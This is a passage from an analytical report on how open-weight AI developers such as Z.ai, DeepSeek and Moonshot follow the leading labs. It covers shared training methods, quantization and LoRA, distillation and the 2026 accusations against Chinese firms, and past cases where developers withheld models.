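Latent attention did not work well for Z.ai at first. On a set of reasoning tasks, a model with latent attention scored 48.9, while one with the alternative scored 53.3. Z.ai traced the problem to the way its training software adjusted the weights. Making the adjustment separately for each part of the attention layer raised the score to 51.8. Z.ai described the fix in its report, so the next developer to combine latent attention with this way of adjusting weights will not have to rediscover it. Moonshot also used latent attention in Kimi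 K2.

DeepSeek's other widely adopted method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, and the training compares each answer with the rest of the group. If answer *i* earns a reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of all rewards) / standard deviation of all rewards.

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem 32 times, the group size Z.ai used, and gets it right 8 times. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Older methods usually trained a second model to estimate how well an answer should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead,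 which saves the computing power the second model would need.

If all 32 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need problems near the limit of a model's ability. Z.ai chose mathematics and science problems that GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2, could solve. Alibaba used GRPO for Qwen3. Z.ai also based GLM-5's reinforcement learning on GRPO, but dropped a term that kept the model close to its starting point and added a published technique for ignoring tokens whose probability differs too much between the training software and the software that generates the answers.

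Z.ai also adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, which DeepSeek published in late 2025. A small added component, the indexer, picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, and the model applies full attention only to those. According to the *GLM-5* report, this cuts attention computation for long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Z.ai converted a model it had already pretrained, so it needed only another 20 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the total training data. Four months later, in GLM-5.2, Z.ai improved the method by using one indexer's choices for four layers in a row, a change DeepSeek is free to copy. At a length of a million tokens, this cuts the operations per token by a factor of 2.9.

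Lambert (2026) argues in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that such deliberate sharing gives Chinese developers a big advantage over Silicon Valley, where technical secrets spread through private conversations. The exchange also extends beyond China. Willison (2026) noticed in *GLM-5.4* that three days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times for each token. Three days is too short for either company to have copied the other, but both could draw on research into repeated layers that goes back to 2018.

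This limits what the leading developers can achieve by withholding methods. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped publishing entirely, other developers could still use latent attention, GRPO and sparse attention. Anyone can also download slime, the reinforcement learning system that Z.ai built and uses to train its models.

### What users change after a release

Once the weights are out, users can adapt a model in several ways that cost far less than training one.

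**Fine-tuning with small added matrices.** Retraining every weight of a model as large as GLM-5.3 takes several times the memory needed to run it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this by leaving the original weights unchanged. Most of a model's weights are in large tables called matrices. For a matrix W, the user trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. GLM-5.2 represents each token internally by 6,144 numbers, and a matrix of 6,144 by 6,144 has 37.7 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they have 196,608 weights together, about 0.5% as many.

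The matrices that LoRA adds are small, so a business can keep one copy of a model and switch between sets of matrices for different jobs. Lambert has suggested this arrangement for companies that build agents, but he says a shortage of good post-training recipes is holding specialised models back. LoRA makes training cheaper but does not supply the data or environments that a model needs to improve.

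Developers usually publish weights with 16 bits each. Users can round them to fewer bits, called **quantization**, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If the weights in a small block lie between −0.8 and 0.7, the software can space those values 0.1 apart and store a weight of 0.234 as 0.2. It also stores the spacing for each block, which takes a little extra memory.

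GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights in its published files, so they take up the following amounts of memory.

| Bits per weight | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 753 billion × 2 bytes | 1,506 gigabytes |
| 8 | 753 billion × 1 byte | 753 gigabytes |
| 4 | 753 billion × ½ byte | 377 gigabytes |

A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes of memory. Only the four-bit version fits, and it leaves room for the keys and values of long texts. It can also run faster, because the chips have to read the weights in use for each token. If a model uses 40 billion weights at a time, the chips read 20 gigabytes per token instead of the 80 they would read at 16 bits.

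Z.ai prepared GLM-5 for quantization by simulating four-bit rounding during part of its post-training, so that the model would lose less quality when users rounded its weights. Most people seem to want quantized versions of a model this size. The GLM-5.3 page lists 37 quantized versions of the model and only three fine-tuned ones.

**Merging.** If two users fine-tune the same model, one for law and one for medicine, a third can average their weights and may get a model with some of both skills. This takes no further training, but the two sets of changes can interfere with each other. Lambert lists a dependable way to merge and share expert models among the breakthroughs open models would need to overtake closed ones, so he apparently doesn't think one exists yet. To preserve the skills from GLM-5's separate training stages, Z.ai used a method that takes more computation, a final round of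 training in which the model learned from its own earlier versions.

**Faster serving.** Free programs such as vLLM and SGLang run open-weight models on many kinds of chip, and their contributors keep making them faster. One common technique is speculative decoding. A small, quick component guesses the next several tokens, and the full model checks them in one step, keeping those that agree with its own predictions. The more guesses the model accepts, the fewer steps it needs. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* reports that Z.ai raised the average from 4.56 to 5.47 tokens per step, a gain of 20%. Users with good hardware can sometimes run models faster than the commercial services do. Lambert knows AI researchers who run GLM-5.2 on their own clusters for this reason.

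### Why speed and cost matter for capability

Faster serving lets a model take more steps in the time available, although it doesn't make the model better at any single step. On ExploitGym, a test with 869 tasks in attacking software, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks when it had two hours for each and 130 when it had six. Kimi K3 went from 36 to 70. Running these models three times as fast gives a similar benefit without changing their weights.

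Improvements to public serving software can also let developers do more post-training for the same money. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is generating attempts, which is the same job as serving users. Z.ai uses the open-source program SGLang to generate them, and reports that improvements across its system made reinforcement learning more than 2.3 times as fast for GLM-5.3.

Training can reduce the cost of using a model by teaching it to reach an answer in fewer tokens. On Z.ai's private coding test, GLM-5.2 completed 23.4% of the tasks, using about 96,000 output tokens per attempt. GLM-5.3, at its middle setting, completed 31.4% using about 50,000. That is about 410,000 tokens per completed task for GLM-5.2 and 159,000 for GLM-5.3. At the same price per token, each completed task would cost about 60% less with GLM-5.3.

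Most of these measured gains came from Z.ai rather than its users. Users benefit from these improvements and spread them, but there is little evidence that the wider community makes large models much more capable.

### How soon frontier performance fits on a home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. These cards cost a few thousand dollars at most and are sold mainly for gaming.

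Home computers can run a new generation of small models that perform as well as last year's large ones. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, for example, would take up 17.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, which is within the 24 gigabytes of memory on a single card. Quantization alone could not produce this result, because the larger models would not fit on such a card even at four bits. The card can hold at most 48 billion parameters at that size, and GLM-5.3 would need 16 cards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model whose weights Z.ai also published, has 320 billion parameters, so it would need seven.

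Home users therefore depend on the same few companies as everyone else. Epoch AI's finding is also more than a year old, and today's agents process much longer texts, which take up additional memory. If the finding still holds, a new capability takes about four months to reach the best open-weight models and up to eight more months to reach a home computer.

### How much progress comes without better base models?

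The GLM-5.3 release shows that post-training can bring large gains from the same base model. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) compares 19 open-weight reasoning models to find out how common this is.

Ivanov needed a measure of how good each base model was before post-training, and used perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then over N tokens

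perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Models split text into tokens differently, so Ivanov adjusted the figures to make them comparable. All the test text was newer than the models' training data, so no model could have memorised it.

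The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from two things, the logarithm of its base model's perplexity and its release date:

ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × date.

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The important number is c, the yearly gain among models whose base models predict text equally well. It came to 6.9 ECI points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), slightly more than the difference between Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3.

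Over the same period, the best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%. If perplexity is a fair measure of a base model, then open-weight models would have made about half their progress even if base models had stopped improving. Ivanov ran the study to test OpenAI's proposal to slow AI development by capping perplexity. Ivanov concluded that, if the result carries over to closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

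One objection is that recent base models train on more code, so the choice of test text might distort the comparison. Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages, code and a mixture of other material, and the result hardly changed. Restricting the study to models from a single company changed it more, though 52% stayed within the margin of error.

Other problems are harder to rule out. The release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months apart from perplexity, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before each answer, distillation from closed models and tuning to public tests. Some of these changes happen before post-training. Z.ai's last stages of base training include long records of agents at work, which could help a model act as an agent without making it much better at predicting web pages. The study also left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large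 for the available machine. Nobody knows whether the gain of 6.9 points a year would continue if base models stopped improving. Developers might put more effort into post-training and speed up, or they might run out of ways to improve a fixed base.

### What still needs a large company

Improving a model at fixed perplexity can still be expensive. Z.ai needed a great deal of computing power, thousands of environments, and a system that could run long tasks in all of them at once. Ivanov's 52% therefore includes a lot of work that only a well-funded organisation can do.

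Ordinary users can quantize a model, merge it with another, add small matrices trained for a particular job and run it on faster software. These changes mostly make existing capabilities cheaper and more widely available. Large-scale post-training can improve the capabilities themselves, and it requires no new base model. Because GLM-5.3's weights and the training software slime are both public, any company that can rent a large cluster could attempt it. More companies can do that than the ten or so that pretrain strong open-weight models, but so far the top open-weight models have come from companies that did their own pretraining.

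Those companies act as if post-training is not enough. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3, which halved the gap to the frontier in July, as a new base model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Yicai's *AI进化速递* (2026) reports that Z.ai may release a model with three trillion parameters in December 2026, after nine months of building on the GLM-5 base. That model would be four times the size of GLM-5, and very few open-weight developers could afford to train it.

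## What do open-weight developers take from the leaders?

Open-weight developers take methods, staff and model outputs from the leading developers, along with proof that something can be done. Outputs probably help them most, because a company that trains on a stronger model's answers benefits from computing power that somebody else paid for. The leading developers could cut off much of the supply of outputs by limiting access to their models. Researchers disagree about how far open-weight models would then fall behind, and nobody has measured it well.

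### Keeping up with a tenth of the computing power

Most open-weight developers have far less computing power than the companies they follow. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026). Ho considers three ways a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up. It could invent better methods, replicate the leaders' methods, or use the leaders' models to improve its own.

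Ho argues that each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Suppose a leader has ten units of computing power and a follower has one. A method that doubles what each unit achieves leaves the ratio at ten to one if both companies use it, but reduces it to five to one if only the follower can.

By that standard, Ho doubts that followers can keep up through invention. Scarce computing power pushes them towards efficient ideas, such as DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO, and they lose less on a failed gamble than a company with much larger training runs would. But AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments, and the leaders can run more of them. Some inventions also save more computing power as training runs get larger. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is one of these. It came from Google, and reasoning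 models came from OpenAI.

That leaves what followers can take from the leaders.

### Proof that something can be done

Once one company shows that a result is possible, others can assign researchers to the problem knowing that it has a solution. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile. His best-documented example is AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's DeepMind that predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than anyone had before. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing it with its own system, RoseTTAFold.

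The academic RoseTTAFold team knew the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the team published RoseTTAFold. On proteins from a 2020 prediction contest, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on average and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. By Ho's rough estimate, the team used about half as much computing power as DeepMind.

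The example shows how quickly a capable team can follow with little information, although this team had some hints about the design and its system was still ten points worse. Similarly, several companies released their own reasoning language models within months of OpenAI's first, even though OpenAI had kept its methods secret.

Withholding weights or methods does not hide the proof that a result is possible. Neither does limiting access if the company announces the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A developer could delay the proof by keeping a finished model entirely secret, but it would earn nothing from selling the model in the meantime. Of the four kinds of restraint, only slower training reliably delays the proof, because there is no result to reveal until the model is trained.

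### Published and inferred methods

Followers learn some methods from the leaders' papers and work out others from what a model does and what its developer reveals about it. This saves them research, but they still have to do a lot of work themselves. Ho points out that even a company that understood a closed model's methods the day it was released would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would keep advancing meanwhile.

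MiniMax and Z.ai use far more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. This also suggests that followers must work out much for themselves, since they would hardly need so many experiments if they could copy finished training recipes.

The leaders can also read everything that the open-weight developers DeepSeek and Z.ai publish, and apply it with ten times the computing power. Ho therefore doubts that replication does much to close the gap, even though it helps everyone progress.

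If leading developers stopped publishing their methods, competitors could no longer learn new ones from their publications. To prevent competitors from inferring methods by studying a model, a company would also have to limit access to it. Neither step would affect what competitors already know.

### Staff and shared suppliers

Researchers who change employers can take unpublished methods with them. Some have moved from leading developers to open-weight ones, for example from OpenAI to Mistral. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer before she founded Thinking Machines.

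But staff also move the other way, and the leaders can pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ho, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Ho's evidence covers pay and careers, so it does not show how much new hires improved any developer's models.

None of the four kinds of restraint stops departing employees from taking what they know to other developers. Employees still know the methods a company withholds from the public, although the company can limit how many of them do. Slower training would give departing staff fewer new discoveries to take with them.

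Open-weight developers also share suppliers with the leaders. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) writes that the leading American developers pay huge sums for new training environments and datasets, which followers later buy at a steep discount. He compares this to chip manufacturing, where the first customers bear most of the cost of a new factory. If the leaders trained more slowly, they would probably order fewer environments, leaving fewer for followers to buy at a discount. Limiting access to the leaders' finished models would not affect this supply.

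### How distillation works

In its original, narrower sense, distillation trains a small model, the student, to match the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives 70% to one word, 20% to another and 10% to a third, the student learns all three numbers. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* traces this method to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. A developer that withholds its model's weights already prevents competitors from distilling it this way, because its service does not give them the full set of probabilities.

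In today's looser sense, distillation needs only the text that the teacher writes. A developer typically goes through these steps:

1. It collects prompts for the skill it wants, such as repairing software. This is now often the hardest part.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code and checking whether it works.
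4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.
5. It continues with reinforcement learning.

In the fourth step, if an answer contains N tokens x₁ to x_N, the training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln q(xₜ | prompt and earlier tokens),

where q is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. This is the same calculation as in pretraining, with the teacher's answers in place of web pages.

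A model's reasoning is especially valuable because its final answer shows little about how to solve similar problems, so closed developers hide much of the reasoning. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects, suggests that Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning because it feared distillation.

Distillation can also reduce the compute needed for later reinforcement learning, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. Suppose a model solves a type of task once in a thousand attempts. With 32 attempts per group, only about 3% of groups (1 − 0.999³²) will contain a success. If training on a teacher's answers raises the success rate to one in ten, about 97% of groups (1 − 0.9³²) will contain one. The student still has to generate all the attempts itself.

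### What a student keeps

DeepSeek tested distillation on models of different sizes by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from its own R1. It used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. The table shows the results on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (a collection of generally easier competition problems) and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions).

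| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept about nine tenths of R1's scores. It was also much smaller relative to R1 than the table suggests, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. Its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

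A very small student model can therefore still do easy mathematics, but smaller students do worse on harder problems and scientific knowledge. The table omits the Qwen models' scores before distillation, so it doesn't show how much they had already learned in pretraining.

Ho used this experiment to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. To match the students by pretraining alone, a developer would need several times as much computing power for their GPQA scores and hundreds of times as much or more for their MATH scores. These estimates differ too much to rely on either one, so Ho also looked for examples that cover a broader range of skills. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. But its developers also used other methods, so distillation could account for at most a factor of six.

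OpenAI's "mini" models are further evidence of this. They probably have several times fewer parameters than the full models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons. The mini models do worse on some tests, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

From this patchy evidence, Ho tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks the tenfold gap severalfold but does not close it. If the gap shrinks by a factor of three to five, the leaders' effective advantage falls to between two and just over three times. The leaders also use distillation to make their own smaller models, but they have no stronger competitor to learn from. Ho therefore considers distillation the most plausible way for followers to keep up.

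### The accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

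Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The three companies allegedly went through resellers who ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and tool use, two of Claude's strongest skills. DeepSeek's requests were more varied. Some asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. This would give DeepSeek a substitute for Claude's actual reasoning, which is hidden. Others asked Claude to grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, or to rewrite politically sensitive questions to be safe under Chinese censorship.

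Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so it evidently valued training on the newest model's outputs.

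None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* in late February. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation in September.

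The Chinese government has responded more forcefully than the companies. In July, American officials said that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusation lacked any real evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, Chen and Li (2026) report in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

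The ministry's point about the technique is correct, since Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method. Anthropic objects to fake accounts and to competitors copying capabilities without permission. But outsiders cannot check its attributions, and the company has a commercial interest. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that favours action against unauthorised distillation, describes the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

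### How much training data the exchanges yield

Soon after the February accusation, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is a lot for post-training. OpenThoughts 3, a well-known public set of reasoning examples, has about 10 billion tokens, and the set that Olmo 3's developers used at the same stage has 20 billion. Lambert thought the extra data could meaningfully improve a model.

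He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, probably the work of a small team running an experiment. That was reasonable in February, but later figures are much larger. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* gives counts from Anthropic's September report. The counts cover different periods, so the last column below converts them to daily averages.

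| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek allegedly made 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed, they would total between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. That would be 5% to 13% of the 28.5 trillion tokens on which Z.ai pretrained GLM-5, a substantial amount even for pretraining.

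The amount of useful data is probably much lower. Developers discard many answers, and an exchange can be a short request to grade one. Some of the traffic may come from engineers using Claude for ordinary programming, although Anthropic says the patterns it found differed from normal use.

Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has by far the highest count, even though it has plenty of data of its own. If Anthropic is right, the figures also contradict an explanation that seemed plausible earlier in the year. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written before Anthropic accused Alibaba, argued that independent companies such as Moonshot distill because they lack good data, and that developers inside large technology companies need distillation much less because they can use data from the rest of the business.

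### How much the outputs matter

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 statement on open-weight models that distillation cannot make Chinese models equal or superior to American ones but can bring them within a few months of the frontier. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing loopholes in its chip export controls. That estimate combines the two measures, so it does not show how much of the lead would come from ending distillation.

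Lambert thinks distillation is useful but not crucial. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he explains that it helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, because a first set of good answers gives the model something to build on. A long process of filtering, further training and reinforcement learning follows. Followers have to pay for the reinforcement learning themselves, because their model must learn from its own attempts rather than Claude's.

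*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that completely cutting Chinese developers off from the leaders' models would not hold them back much. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils from other models. Without another model to learn from, a developer can have its own model attempt each problem many times, train it on the successful attempts and repeat the process. DeepSeek had already shown that this was possible by training a version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, without any reasoning examples to start from.

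Beren also compares distillation with the leading developers' practice of paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could hire experts too, but buying a model's answers is cheaper and quicker. Interconnected found little sign of a good data industry in China, though its author expects one to grow if developers need it. Losing access to the leaders' models would therefore cost Chinese companies money and delay them by some months, and would probably hurt most in skills for which nobody had yet published good examples.

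The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to establish whether a particular model learned from a leader's model. After the American accusations, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Other researchers complained about the lack of evidence and pointed to K3's technical innovations, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. Lambert thinks K3 probably did not learn from Claude Fable 5, which came out too late. The timing does not rule out earlier Claude models, however, and Anthropic's count for Moonshot covers the last months before K3's release.

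The policy researcher Miles Brundage has noted the lack of good quantitative estimates of how much distillation contributes. Test scores cannot provide them because, as SCSP points out, the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models does not show how much of the progress came from distillation rather than the companies' own engineering. A developer could measure the difference by training one base model twice, with and without a closed model's answers, and then giving both versions the same reinforcement learning. No Chinese developer has published such a comparison.

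Lambert and Beren probably explain the largest gains better, since reinforcement learning now takes up so much of post-training. But companies would hardly put so much effort into distillation, and on a growing scale, if it made little difference. Distillation most likely helps followers start sooner on each new skill and saves them scarce computing power, while most of the later improvement depends on their own training.

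Restraint that delays or limits access would close this channel. In February, Lambert thought distillation was almost impossible to stop while a model was sold through so many services. Anthropic has since reported some success without withdrawing its models. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's October update says that new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro later that month, but the launch is weak evidence of whether Moonshot needs Claude, because it could have trained the model on answers it had collected earlier.

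Even if the leaders cut off all access to their models, open-weight developers could still use other models as teachers, training on their outputs. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that the developers of leading open training recipes have struggled to switch to stronger ones. A smaller model sometimes works better. Open-weight models are now good enough to be teachers, and nobody can revoke access to weights that have been downloaded.

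### What flows back to the leaders

Several prominent American developers have also launched products based on Chinese open-weight models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. Thinking Machines legally used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning Inkling. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that it could not have used GPT or Claude in the same way, because their terms forbid it. Capabilities that a Chinese company took from a closed American model could therefore reach other American developers through the Chinese company's open-weight model.

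There is much less evidence about whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google distil other developers' models. China's Ministry of Commerce said that American developers distil Chinese models, but it named no companies. Ho has heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs, but is unsure how much weight to give them. A leader generally has less to gain from training on a weaker model's answers, unless that model is unusually good at something.

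Published methods are probably more useful to the leaders than to smaller developers such as DeepSeek. A technique that cuts computing needs by a tenth would save ten times as much computing power at a company with ten times as many chips as DeepSeek. The leaders rarely describe their training in detail, so outsiders can't tell how many of these methods they have adopted. If the leaders slowed their own training, they could still read their competitors' reports, but those competitors would have fewer new closed models to learn from.

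## What happened when leading developers held back in the past?

Open-weight developers have taken between four months and just over two years to match the best-known withheld models. In five cases between 2019 and 2024, OpenAI withheld weights, methods or access while it continued training. In 2026, restraint extended to training when OpenAI paused some of its work and Anthropic postponed a pretraining run. These pauses were short, the leading developers did not coordinate them, and strong open-weight models kept coming out.

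### How long each match took

The table shows the number of days from the announcement of a withheld model to the day anyone could download the weights of a roughly comparable one. The lag in the earlier sections instead starts from whichever closed model first reached the same score.

| Withheld model | Announced | What the developer kept back | Comparable open-weight model | Weights published | Days |
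|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | Full weights, for nine months | OpenGPT-2 | 22 August 2019 | 189 |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | Weights | BLOOM | 12 July 2022 | 775 |
| DALL-E 2 | 6 April 2022 | Weights and, at first, public access | Stable Diffusion | 22 August 2022 | 138 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Weights, design and training details | Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 497 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Weights, methods and full reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
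| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Weights and public access | Kimi K3.1 Pro (on some tests) | 4 November 2026 | 211 |

Withholding GPT-3's weights kept a model of that strength out of general circulation for about two years, since there would have been no delay if OpenAI had published them on the first day. The effect of withholding methods or access is much harder to estimate. Followers would have needed time to train their own models even with full information, and nobody knows how much of each delay they spent working out what OpenAI had not told them.

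### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so at first it published only a version about a twelfth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model on 5 November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published the weights for their own version of GPT-2 75 days before OpenAI released its weights. OpenAI had not released its training data, which consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, so the students gathered a similar collection. They used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that others could easily do the same, and that researchers needed such models to learn to detect machine-written text. Connor Leahy, a student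 in Munich, had also tried to replicate GPT-2 that summer but decided not to release the result, which made little difference once the Brown students released theirs.

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2. OpenAI sold access to it and never published the weights. It said that sales would pay for research and that it could cut off customers who misused the model. But its paper described the model's design, size and mixture of training data, so developers trying to match it mainly lacked computing power.

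A volunteer group called EleutherAI formed that summer to reproduce GPT-3. A year later it released GPT-J, which had 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the full-size GPT-3. GPT-J performed about as well as OpenAI's small version of GPT-3.

Two models of that size followed in 2022. In May, Meta released OPT-175B, the largest of its OPT models, only to researchers who applied for it. Lambert includes OPT, along with the logbook Meta's engineers kept during training, among the key models for research. Hardware failures alone forced the engineers to restart the run at least 35 times in two months. BLOOM came out in July, and anyone could download it. More than a thousand researchers had worked on it, using a French public supercomputer and a grant of computing time worth about €3 million.

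BLOOM usually did worse than GPT-3 on English tests, so a stricter comparison would give a longer interval. In February 2023, 1,002 days after GPT-3's announcement, Meta announced LLaMA, whose 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests. Meta intended to give the weights only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them within about a week.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI worried that people would use DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, to make fake photographs of real people and violent or sexual images. It therefore gave access to a small group of testers first, then to people on a waiting list. Less than five months later, the start-up Stability AI and its academic partners released Stable Diffusion, another image generator. Its developers put the computing cost at about $600,000.

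Stable Diffusion's developers needed very little from OpenAI. Researchers in Munich had published the method behind it, latent diffusion, in December 2021, and the German non-profit LAION had released a collection of more than five billion captioned images in March 2022. Both came before DALL-E 2's announcement, so an open model of this kind would probably have appeared even without DALL-E 2, though DALL-E 2 may have brought it more attention and money.

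The open release also bypassed OpenAI's precautions. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but it was a separate piece of software that users could switch off. OpenAI dropped its waiting list 37 days after Stable Diffusion came out. OpenAI credited better safety systems, and it is unclear how much the new competition influenced the decision.

### GPT-4 and o1

OpenAI revealed much less about GPT-4 than about GPT-3. It left the model's size, design, data and training compute out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. Meta still passed GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 405B, which had a simpler design than the one reported for GPT-4. Llama used all of its parameters for each token, while press reports described GPT-4 as using only some.

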